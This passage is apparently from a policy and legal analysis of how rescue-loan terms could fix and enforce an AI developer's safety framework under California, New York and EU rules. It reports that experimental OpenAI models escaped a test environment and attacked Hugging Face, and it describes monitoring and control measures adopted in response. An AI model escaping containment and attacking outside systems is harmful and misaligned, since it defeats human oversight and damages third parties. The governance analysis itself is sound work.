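A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The act does not specify how to count violations, so releasing one model without the promised safeguards could be a single violation or many. If it were a single violation, the penalty would be negligible for a company worth $850 billion.

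### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman had described the model as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category of the company's Preparedness Framework. No penalty appears to have followed. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, and a safety covenant would produce disputes of the same kind.

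A much more serious event was largely outside the act. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. This is because the act counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and counts a model deceiving its developer only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hack that injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars will usually fall outside the definition.

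OpenAI then asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

The state used other laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation by August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. California's unfair-competition law also covers business practices that another statute forbids,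 so SB 53 could still play a part. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

A lender can take some comfort from the suit, because a state can act against misleading safety claims even when a framework's terms do not help its case. But the state acted after the harm, and a court case of this size may take years. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that at the start of December, Bonta and a state senator were also introducing a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

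### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January, has the same computing and revenue tests as SB 53, the same duty to publish and comply with a framework, and the same 30 days for justifying a material modification.

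The differences are mostly administrative. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can make rules, including ones that require developers to send it their frameworks. It could probably require developers to explain revisions better, but nothing in the bill lets it veto them. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

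In the EU, the AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code has the most detailed rules on revisions:

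- Signatories must assess the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it.
- The assessment must cover how well the framework fits the company's current and expected models, and must record every instance of non-adherence and the reasons for it.
- Every update needs a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date.
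- The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must get unredacted access to each update within five business days of the company's confirming it.

The Code also requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art" and to have measurable risk tiers. The company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that gutted its framework would have trouble meeting these terms. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, though it does not seem to have done so yet.

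| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Review of the framework | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if in doubt |
| After a change | Public text and justification within 30 days, if material | Same as California | Changelog, and full text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Government consent to a change | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
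| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

### How a developer could comply and still promise less

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model whose hacking ability exceeds a certain threshold until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. This invented example applies the rules in SB 53 at each step.

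1. A new model crosses the threshold, and the testers break the safeguards. If the developer released it now, California could sue for breach of the framework.
2. The developer changes its promise. It will now "take account of" the testers' findings before a release.
3. It releases the model the same week, with a summary of the risk assessment that it conducted under the new text.
4. Within 30 days it publishes the new framework and a justification, which might be that rivals already sell similar models.

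The Attorney General would have little to sue over. The framework still describes the developer's approach to outside testing, and the developer followed it. The justification may well be true, and so not misleading. The act does not let a court consider whether the justification was good enough or whether the public is now in more danger.

The developer's position has one weak point. Between the second step and the fourth, the old promise is still on its website, and the act requires it to comply with the framework it publishes. The Attorney General could argue that the old text applied until the new one appeared. The developer would answer that a 30-day allowance makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication. The act does not settle this. But even if the state won, the next developer could avoid the problem by publishing the new text first and releasing the model an hour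 later.

The Code would make this harder in Europe, since the AI Office would quickly see the new text and could ask whether it was still state-of-the-art. Even there, the change would take effect without anyone's permission.

No developer is known to have rewritten its framework to release a particular model, and the risk of bad publicity deters this somewhat. A company close to bankruptcy might worry less about publicity than about making payroll. A disclosure law also works partly by warning customers and investors, who can then leave, but a government that has already lent the company money can't leave as easily.

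### Two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for regulators that follows these laws closely. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific obligations, including those in SB 53 and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. According to Zhu, Anthropic promises in its Frontier Compliance Framework to provide a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in nearly the same words as SB 53.

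There are good reasons for the split. A company that faces penalties for breaking a document will want it to be precise and modest, and might stop making ambitious promises if they all became enforceable. Regulators also need particular subjects covered in a particular form. But as a result, the commitments a funder would most want may be in the document with the weaker legal force.

OpenAI's legally required framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the EU Code singles out, whereas its older Preparedness Framework no longer covers political manipulation. A contract that enforced only the Preparedness Framework could therefore miss a risk that OpenAI already has to address in Europe.

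The older policies may also not be fully voluntary in California. The act defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. The Midas Project's accusation depended on that interpretation, and OpenAI published its separate legal document three months later. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has now designated one. No court has decided the question. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to claims about both documents.

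Rescue terms should not depend on that argument. They would have to name each document that binds the borrower and provide that the stricter commitment applies where two documents differ.

### What a contract could add

None of these laws requires government consent to changes in a framework, but a rescue contract could. In the invented example, the second step would need the funder's agreement, and the promise to the testers would stay in force until the funder agreed.

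A contract could also give the government better access. California receives summaries of internal risk assessments on a schedule that the developer can propose, and developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. To see more, Bonta had to open an investigation and serve a subpoena. A lender could instead require full test results, access to unreleased models and interviews with staff as conditions of the loan. The federal testing arrangement of 2026 gives the government early access to some models, but it is a poor substitute because it is voluntary.

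A lender could also have far larger financial remedies. If it pays in instalments, it can withhold the next one, which would affect a failing firm more than a $1 million penalty.

Finally, a contract would remain in force even if the state laws were overridden. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them, while letting Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December. The privacy group EPIC was still arguing at the end of November that no president or agency can erase state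 AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress can override them, though, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A stricter safety covenant would cause no conflict, because the developer could obey both. But if the rescue terms required a developer to supply a model to a federal agency by a fixed date, and the safeguards its framework called for were not ready, the developer could argue that its California duty to follow the framework no longer applied. The contract could prevent this by stating that nothing in it requires the developer to breach its framework or state law. The New York amendment, as introduced, has no equivalent exception.

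### The legal authority for a US rescue

A federal agency needs a statute to lend to a failing company, and that statute also determines what conditions the agency may attach. The main precedent is the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which Congress passed on 3 October 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed. It let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets from financial institutions "on such terms and conditions as are determined by the Secretary". Troubled assets meant mortgages and related securities, and any other financial instrument that the Secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability. The Treasury soon used the second part of the definition to buy shares in banks.

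Congress required only a few conditions. The Treasury generally had to take warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and impose some limits on executive pay. In February 2009 Congress tightened the pay limits and applied them to companies that already had the money. So a legislature can tighten rescue terms afterwards, although a lender with only a contract would need the borrower's consent.

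The car companies are the closest comparison for an AI developer, since they were not banks either. A bill to lend to them passed the House but failed in the Senate on 11 December 2008. Eight days later President George W. Bush announced $17.4 billion in loans to General Motors and Chrysler from the bank rescue fund. Besides limiting pay, the terms let the government inspect the companies' books, block transactions above $100 million, and call in the loans if the companies failed to show by 31 March 2009 that they could become viable. The companies also had to comply with federal fuel-efficiency and emissions rules.

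All of this rested on the general power to set terms and conditions, so the loans show that a rescuer can obtain access, a veto over some decisions and a promise to obey public-interest rules without a statute listing each one. But the emissions condition repeated duties the companies already had by law, whereas a safety covenant would turn a company's own policy into a duty. The general wording seems broad enough for that, but nobody has tested it.

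The courts never settled whether the Treasury could lend to carmakers under a law about financial institutions. Indiana pension funds that held Chrysler debt raised the point in 2009. The federal appeals court in New York held that they lacked standing, and the Supreme Court later set aside that judgment because the case was moot. A court today would be less likely to accept the government's interpretation of an unclear statute, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on such questions.

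The power to make new commitments under the 2008 act expired in October 2010. The Federal Reserve can still lend in emergencies, but since 2010 it can do so only through programmes with broad eligibility, and it cannot lend to save a single company from bankruptcy. An administration might use other funds beyond their usual purpose. The government paid for its Intel stake in 2025 largely with CHIPS Act grants, but those were for chip manufacturing. A large, open rescue of an AI developer would almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

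That act would have to cover AI developers by name or by a definition that clearly includes them. It should expressly permit conditions on testing, release and security, so that the borrower could not argue that the agency had exceeded its powers. It would also need to fund staff who can evaluate a model, since the Treasury has few.

Congress would then have to decide whether to make the safety covenant compulsory. The 2008 wording let the Treasury demand almost anything, but the Treasury demanded little from the banks. If the new act only permitted a covenant, officials would have to negotiate one with the company, perhaps over a single weekend. If the act barred any payment until the company had signed one, officials could not bargain the covenant away. But a compulsory clause drafted in a crisis could be a bad one, and officials could improve on it only if Congress had set it as a minimum.

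## Writing one fixed version into the rescue terms

A contract can include an outside document by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The reference can be fixed, pointing to one dated version, or moving, pointing to whichever version is current. The sample clauses below are invented. For a rescue of OpenAI, a moving clause might read as follows.

> The Borrower shall comply with its Preparedness Framework, as the Borrower may amend it from time to time.

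A fixed clause is only slightly longer:

> The Borrower shall comply with the Preparedness Framework, Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, as it appears in Schedule 1. No later change to that document alters the Borrower's duties under this Agreement.

Under the moving clause, OpenAI could change its safety obligations to the government by rewriting its own framework. American courts are wary of promises that the party making them can change at will. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to enforce a gym chain's arbitration agreement against a former employee, because the company had kept the power to change the agreement even for disputes that had already arisen. A rescue loan would probably survive that kind of challenge, since the borrower also promises to repay the money. But a court would struggle to find that OpenAI had breached the safety covenant if it had rewritten its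 framework the day before.

When a federal agency writes a private engineering standard into a regulation, the reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, and the agency must amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. Otherwise the private standards body could change the law by revising its standard. The case for a fixed reference is stronger in a rescue, because the company that writes the framework would also have to obey it.

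A moving reference picks up improvements without a new negotiation, so it is reasonable for a standard that a neutral body maintains. A fixed reference is the better starting point for a borrower's own framework, though the drafter then has to choose the document, the date and the sentences.

### Which document, and which company

OpenAI's two frameworks differ in the harms and models they cover and in what they require. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for regulators, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But it mainly covers released models, along with some internal ones that might get around human oversight. Only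 the Preparedness Framework contains an instruction for staff to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold. A lender that wrote only one framework into the rescue terms would leave out either the smaller disasters or the requirement to halt development.

Attaching a whole framework also brings in its disclaimers. The Preparedness Framework has an appendix of safeguards that OpenAI calls illustrative and not a definitive checklist. In the same appendix, OpenAI writes that it "will require" a list of security practices for High models, such as regular outside audits. In a dispute, the borrower could argue that the disclaimer covers the audits too. Copying the table of planned safeguards from Anthropic's policy into a contract would create a similar problem, because Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column listing them is only an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The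 lender would have to attach those other documents, including the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The rescue terms should attach the text of the framework, not just cite its version number. Zhu found that developers have sometimes replaced a published file without changing its label.

The covenant must also bind the right company. According to OpenAI, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's code. A government might instead lend to a parent company or a subsidiary that owns data centres, and a promise about model testing would be worthless if the borrower trains no models. Lenders usually handle this by having the borrower promise to make its affiliates comply too. The contract would also need to pass the duty on to anyone who buys the models.

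### Which date

A developer in trouble will usually know it long before the government does, and in that time it can rewrite its framework without anyone's consent. Fixing the text as of the day of signing, the obvious choice, would include any such changes. No developer is known to have rewritten its framework ahead of a rescue, but an ordinary revision by Anthropic shows how much a few days can matter.

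On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the rules that protect its more dangerous models against theft. Until then, the footnote had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

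Anthropic logged the change openly and called it minor. It may simply have learned, while preparing the release, which attackers it could realistically stop. Still, a loan signed on 13 May would have required protection against more people than a loan signed on 15 May. Anthropic then published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so in a year like that the choice of date could easily decide which text applies.

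Bankruptcy law already looks back at what failing firms did shortly before they collapsed. In the US, a trustee can generally recover payments that favoured one creditor in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or in the year before it if the creditor was an insider. Rescue terms could treat the framework in the same way:

> If any version of the framework in force during the 24 months before this Agreement contained a stronger commitment on the same subject, the stronger commitment applies.

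The length of the period determines which versions it covers. For a rescue in December 2026, a 24-month period would cover OpenAI's first framework, which was in force until April 2025 and had the "medium risk" limit on releases that Fortune reported. A 12-month period would exclude that framework but cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied until February 2026. A six-month period would exclude both.

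A framework's strongest commitments are rarely all in one version. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework made firmer promises about safeguards than its successors, but version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, which did not exist under version 2.2. Choosing the stronger sentence each time would produce a document whose thresholds and safeguards do not match. Officials would probably do better to choose one version as the base and add a short list of older commitments. They could prepare that list before any crisis, since most of the old versions are public.

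A look-back could also put the borrower in default on the first day. OpenAI has since cleared Astra, a model at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, for release with safeguards it judged sufficient. The 2023 framework scored models after accounting for safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that Astra would count as medium. The contract should settle such cases in advance by exempting products already on sale or setting a deadline for them to comply.

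A more general objection is that developers may write less cautious texts if they know their most cautious one could become a loan condition. Companies do respond to this kind of pressure, as the separate documents for regulators show. But most developers are unlikely to need a rescue at any given time, so the effect is probably small. It is still one reason not to look back five years when choosing the version.

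### Turning sentences into covenants

Developers' frameworks describe what "we" plan to do. A covenant needs a person who must act, an event that triggers the duty, a required act and usually a deadline. The table rewrites two passages from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and three from different versions of Anthropic's policy as illustrative covenants.

| Source | What the developer wrote | Possible covenant |
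|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At the Critical threshold, "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards | The Borrower shall stop developing the model, and shall not resume until it has written, installed and tested the safeguards. |
| OpenAI | "We expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical | The Borrower shall give the Lender an updated framework before it continues work on any model that may have reached Critical. |
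| Anthropic, version 2.2 | When a model can do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks, "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard | The Borrower shall meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, as it appears in Schedule 1, before it trains any more capable model. |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | The Borrower shall keep filters that block at least as many attacks as the version named in Schedule 2, and shall test them every three months. |
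| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Keep to the safeguards in a Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | The Borrower shall keep every safeguard in its latest Risk Report unless it installs one at least as protective. |

Read alone, OpenAI's halt provision lets development resume once the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could mean only writing down what they would be. Elsewhere, the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of Critical models during development. A written plan therefore probably would not satisfy the whole document, but it would satisfy a contract that copied only the table containing the halt.

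OpenAI did not update the framework as it had expected to. On 1 September 2026 the company designated Astra as Critical while the April 2025 text was still in force. This broke no promise, because the word "expect" made the statement a forecast. A covenant would have required OpenAI to write the rules for Critical models before it had one, or to stop work until the rules were written.

Anthropic's sentence about filters is the closest of the five to a ready-made covenant because it has a baseline. In January 2025 the company reported that an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers had cut the success rate of attacks on a model from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts. A contract could name that version and that test. But a borrower could tune its filters to a fixed test, and human attackers invent new methods, so the lender would need new attacks for each test.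 Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. A lender should therefore require the company to maintain and test the filters, but not to promise that nobody will beat them.

As written, the last row lets Anthropic keep a safeguard or report that it has dropped it. The covenant removes the second option.

In a contract, "may" gives permission and creates no duty. The Preparedness Framework has several such sentences, including one under which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion". Copying that sentence into a covenant gives the lender nothing to enforce. The framework's sentence on outside testing uses "will", but it commits OpenAI to work with outside testers only if OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and when such testing is available and feasible. Rewording these sentences as firm duties would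 change their meaning, so the government would have to bargain for them as new promises.

Anthropic promises only to "openly grade" its progress on the goals in its Roadmap. A contract could make the goals binding, but Anthropic writes them, so it would have good reason to make the next ones easy. Goals also go out of date quickly. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it had already met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A contract that fixed the original goals would have required Anthropic to launch projects it had already launched. It would be more useful to require the company to set dated goals, publish its own grades and explain every goal it lowers. The government could also make one or two of the most important existing goals compulsory.

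If the fixed text includes OpenAI's competitor clause, which allows looser safeguards after a rival's reckless release, the lender has agreed to it. The simplest solution is a contract term suspending the clause until the borrower has repaid the loan. The company would object that after such a release it could lose customers while keeping costly safeguards that no longer prevent much harm. That could happen, and the government would then risk its own money by refusing to loosen the safeguards. In that case, the borrower could ask for relief rather than decide for itself that it qualifies.

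### How a court reads a vague promise

Any negotiation, especially a short one, will leave some vague wording in the terms. American contract cases give a fair idea of how a court would treat it.

In 1972 the Falstaff Brewing Corporation bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The brand lost money, and Falstaff cut its advertising sharply. In 1979 a federal appeals court in New York held that Falstaff had broken its promise because it had considered only its own profits. But the court also accepted that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself to keep the promise. A rescued developer would rely on that limit, since a firm close to failure can nearly always argue that one more expense would bankrupt it.

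"Aim to" and "strive to" are weaker than "best efforts". A court might read them as statements of intention that create no duty, or as a duty to make an honest attempt. Some New York courts have refused to enforce even a "best efforts" promise where the contract had no clear guidelines for measuring the effort.

The central promise in OpenAI's framework has a related problem. AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version better organised than the old one, but complained that the sections on safeguards mostly lack any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for how much is sufficient. A court applying those words would consider their ordinary meaning and then how the parties had behaved. Courts give great weight to conduct that one side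 knew about and did not object to. If the government knew that OpenAI had released three models with weak safeguards and did not complain, it would find it hard to object to a fourth.

American courts often resolve ambiguities in a government contract against the government, because its lawyers usually wrote the contract. In a rescue, the company would have written the framework and the government would have attached it to the contract, so either side could claim that the other was the drafter. A sentence in the contract that treats the company as the framework's drafter would prevent this argument.

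Numbers and dates are the best protection. In version 2.2, Anthropic used "act promptly" for cases where it could not put safeguards in place immediately. The contract could replace that with "within ten days". Where nobody can supply a number, the contract has to name someone to decide.

### The Pentagon's frozen standard

The main precedent for tying a contract to one version of a changing document comes from American defence contracting. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must protect it according to Special Publication 800-171, a cybersecurity standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, tied each contract to the version in effect when the Pentagon issued the solicitation, unless the contracting officer authorised something else, so later revisions usually did not affect existing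 contracts.

In spring 2024 NIST was about to replace Revision 2, from 2020, with Revision 3. If the clause had stayed the same, every new solicitation would have required Revision 3 from the day NIST published it. On 2 May the Pentagon issued a class deviation, an order that changes a standard clause across many contracts at once. The deviation required Revision 2 by name. NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May.

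The Pentagon said it wanted to give industry time for a more deliberate transition. It was also setting up a certification programme, CMMC, in which many contractors need an outside assessor to check their security against Revision 2's 110 requirements. Revision 3 reorganised these into 97 and left blanks for each agency to fill, such as how often a contractor must run a particular check. The Pentagon had not yet filled them. Without one fixed version, contractors would also have needed to apply different revisions to different contracts, often on the same computers.

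The deviation prevented that confusion, but it held contractors to Revision 2, which NIST withdrew when it published Revision 3. Contractors therefore did not have to meet Revision 3's new group of requirements on supplier security, and those that moved to Revision 3 early still had to show that they met Revision 2. The deviation had no end date. The Pentagon published its values for the blanks in April 2025, but when CMMC began to appear in contracts that November, assessments still used Revision 2, eighteen months after Revision 3 replaced it.

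The Pentagon precedent shows that a funder can quickly fix a version across thousands of contracts, and that it can be slow to lift the freeze. It is less useful for predicting how the borrower will behave. NIST writes its standard in public and gains nothing by weakening it, so the Pentagon was protecting contractors from a sudden change, whereas a government that froze a developer's framework would be protecting itself from the developer. Most of the changes Zhu counted in existing commitments weakened them, so freezing a framework would probably lose less protection than the Pentagon's freeze did, at least at first.

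### What a freeze would have done in 2026

Suppose a government had made rescue loans to Anthropic and OpenAI on 1 January 2026, and each contract had fixed the version of the company's safety framework in force that day. Neither company needed a rescue, and the example is only meant to test the clause against actual events.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February and dropped its implied promise to pause. Under the loan, Anthropic would still have been bound by its old promise to the government to describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold", and to have them in place. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A lender with the old text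 could have asked the narrower question of whether the safeguards in version 2.2 were in place.

Freezing version 2.2 would have kept the pause commitment along with its exceptions, the allowance for interim measures and the footnote about rivals. The frozen text would also have lacked the ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic expected to need for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic planned to describe them in a future update, but version 3.0 moved away from levels like ASL-4 before it had done so. The frozen contract would have obliged Anthropic to write the missing standards before it trained such a model, but it would not have set how strict they had to be.

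OpenAI's year was a harder test of a fixed version. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The fixed text would have covered that slowdown.

It would not clearly have covered what OpenAI added next. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI described several new protections for its research systems:

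- It isolated programs that run code written by a model, so that a break-in at one service would not by itself open the internet or other internal networks.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and to all tests in which a model uses tools. This applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had not reached Critical.
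- It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system noticed something worrying. For the most serious alerts, if staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

The April 2025 framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model at the High cyber threshold, but only for large-scale internal use. It has no rule requiring OpenAI to monitor training runs below Critical. For Astra, a lender could have argued that the general duty to minimize risk during development already required such monitoring. For models like Sol, the lender would have had little to rely on.

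OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and wrote that the wider security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that needed to save money would soon consider cutting an expense of that size. Under the fixed text, OpenAI could have switched off the monitoring for its less capable models without breaching the loan.

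OpenAI judged the text outdated, writing that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dated to 2023. Nearly six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

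That delay also counts against a moving reference, which would have pointed to the same April 2025 text throughout those weeks because OpenAI had changed its practice but not its framework. A lender that wanted to keep the new protections would have needed to bind OpenAI to the new practice directly.

### Letting the borrower do more, and setting a review date

The first repair is to treat the fixed text as a minimum. The borrower must do at least that much and may always do more:

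> Schedule 1 sets the least that the Borrower must do. The Borrower may adopt stronger safeguards at any time without the Lender's consent.

In version 3.1 of its own policy, Anthropic similarly clarified that it remains free to pause development even if the policy does not require it. In a loan, this freedom needs protection from the other covenants, because rescue lenders usually want the company to become profitable and may set targets for revenue or cash. OpenAI's August measures delayed its research and kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks. A borrower that did the same could miss a financial target and default because it was careful. The contract should therefore extend any financial deadline the borrower misses because of a safety pause, once the borrower has shown the lender evidence for the delay. Without that requirement, a company with a failing product could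 call every delay a safety pause.

A minimum works well when a developer adds safeguards but badly when it replaces them. A developer that adds monitoring to its existing filters has clearly done more. If it replaces a filter with identity checks on customers, it may stop more anonymous novices but fewer people using stolen accounts. Named tests have the same problem, because an old test can become uninformative for newer models. The contract could keep the old measure in force until the borrower shows that the new one protects at least as well, but somebody would then have to judge the evidence.

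The rescue terms must also cover safeguards the borrower adds voluntarily. If each one became compulsory on adoption, the borrower would hesitate to try new ones. But if they all stayed optional, the borrower could drop the August monitoring overnight. A reasonable compromise would be to let the borrower withdraw an extra safeguard only after giving 60 days' notice and its reasons, so that the lender has time to object or to ask for the safeguard to be added to the schedule.

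The second fix is to write the framework into the rescue terms as it stood on a set date. Rescue loans last longer than individual versions of a safety framework, however. The 2008 loans to General Motors and Chrysler were due to run for three years. If a three-year loan made in September 2023 had locked in the first version of Anthropic's policy, that text would have applied until September 2026, even though Anthropic had replaced it eight times by then.

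It is safer to set a review date than an expiry date, and to leave the old text in force until the parties agree on a new one. If the text simply lapsed on a set date, the borrower could escape it by rejecting every proposed replacement until then. The old text may be poor by the time of the review, but the borrower will want changes too, since it has to keep following rules that no longer fit its models.

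A yearly review would also have been too slow for 2026. OpenAI already promises to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but a yearly review in April 2026 would have come three months before the attack on Hugging Face. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI lists other reasons that could affect when it makes an assessment, including changes in model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, though its own legal team weighs them. The rescue terms could make certain events trigger a review automatically:

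> The parties shall review Schedule 1 every six months, and also within 30 days after (a) the Borrower finds that a model may have reached its highest threshold, (b) one of its models breaks into an outside system, or (c) the Borrower states publicly that its framework is no longer adequate. Schedule 1 remains in force until the parties agree on a replacement.

Under the hypothetical loan to OpenAI, a regular review would have fallen at the start of July. The attack on Hugging Face later that month would have triggered a second review, and the finding on Astra and the statement of August 18 would have triggered two more. These reviews would have merged into one negotiation, beginning while OpenAI was still deciding what its new protections should be.

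A borrower could avoid a review under (c) by no longer admitting that its framework was out of date, so the lender should be able to call for a review itself. The lender would also need some bargaining power during the review, and by then it might have paid out all the money. It could keep back one instalment until the parties agree on a new text, so that a borrower that stalled would delay its own payment.

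## Requiring government approval for changes

A fixed text with scheduled reviews still leaves months in which the borrower may want to change one sentence or replace one test. Change approval handles those requests. The borrower asks, a government reviewer answers, and the contract settles what happens if no answer comes. An invented procedure might run like this:

1. The borrower files a marked-up copy of the framework and a table of every change. The table gives the old words, the new words, the reason, and whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment.
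2. A reviewer checks the table and sorts the changes into those that need only notice and those that need consent.
3. A clock of, say, 30 days starts when the filing is complete. A request for more information stops it.
4. The reviewer consents, or refuses and gives reasons.
5. If the clock runs out first, the contract treats the silence as consent or as refusal.

The table of changes matters because developers' own summaries are a poor guide to what changed. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months. Microsoft's changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't show that the discussions would become less frequent. Of the eight revisions Zhu used to calculate an overall rate of silent changes, Google DeepMind's version 3.1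 had the lowest rate, but its changelog fully identified none of the six changes that weakened the framework.

Zhu proposes a legal duty to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, but foresees that developers might comply in form only. A contract can address this more firmly than a disclosure law by providing that if the borrower leaves a change off the list or labels a weakening as a strengthening, the change has no effect and the old wording still binds. The borrower would then have its own reason to be thorough.

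The duty has to cover every edit, whether or not the version number changes. When Meta replaced its version 1.1 in March 2025 without relabelling it, one edit changed "i.e." to "e.g." in a definition, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu judged this immaterial, but a lender that knew about the edit might disagree. A simple layout is enough to show the changes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) prints the August and November versions of a model framework side by side, with a key to the passages that come from the EU Code or California's act. A lender would also need a column showing whether each change strengthens or weakens the framework.

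Whether silence counts as consent or refusal affects the balance of power more than any other part of the procedure. If silence counts as consent, the borrower benefits when the reviewer is overworked. It could file fifty changes in the week before a holiday, and any the reviewer had not reached within 30 days would take effect. The reviewer's natural defence would be to refuse everything by form letter. If silence counts as refusal, the government can block a change without acting or explaining why, and a borrower whose old tests no longer work would have to keep running them.

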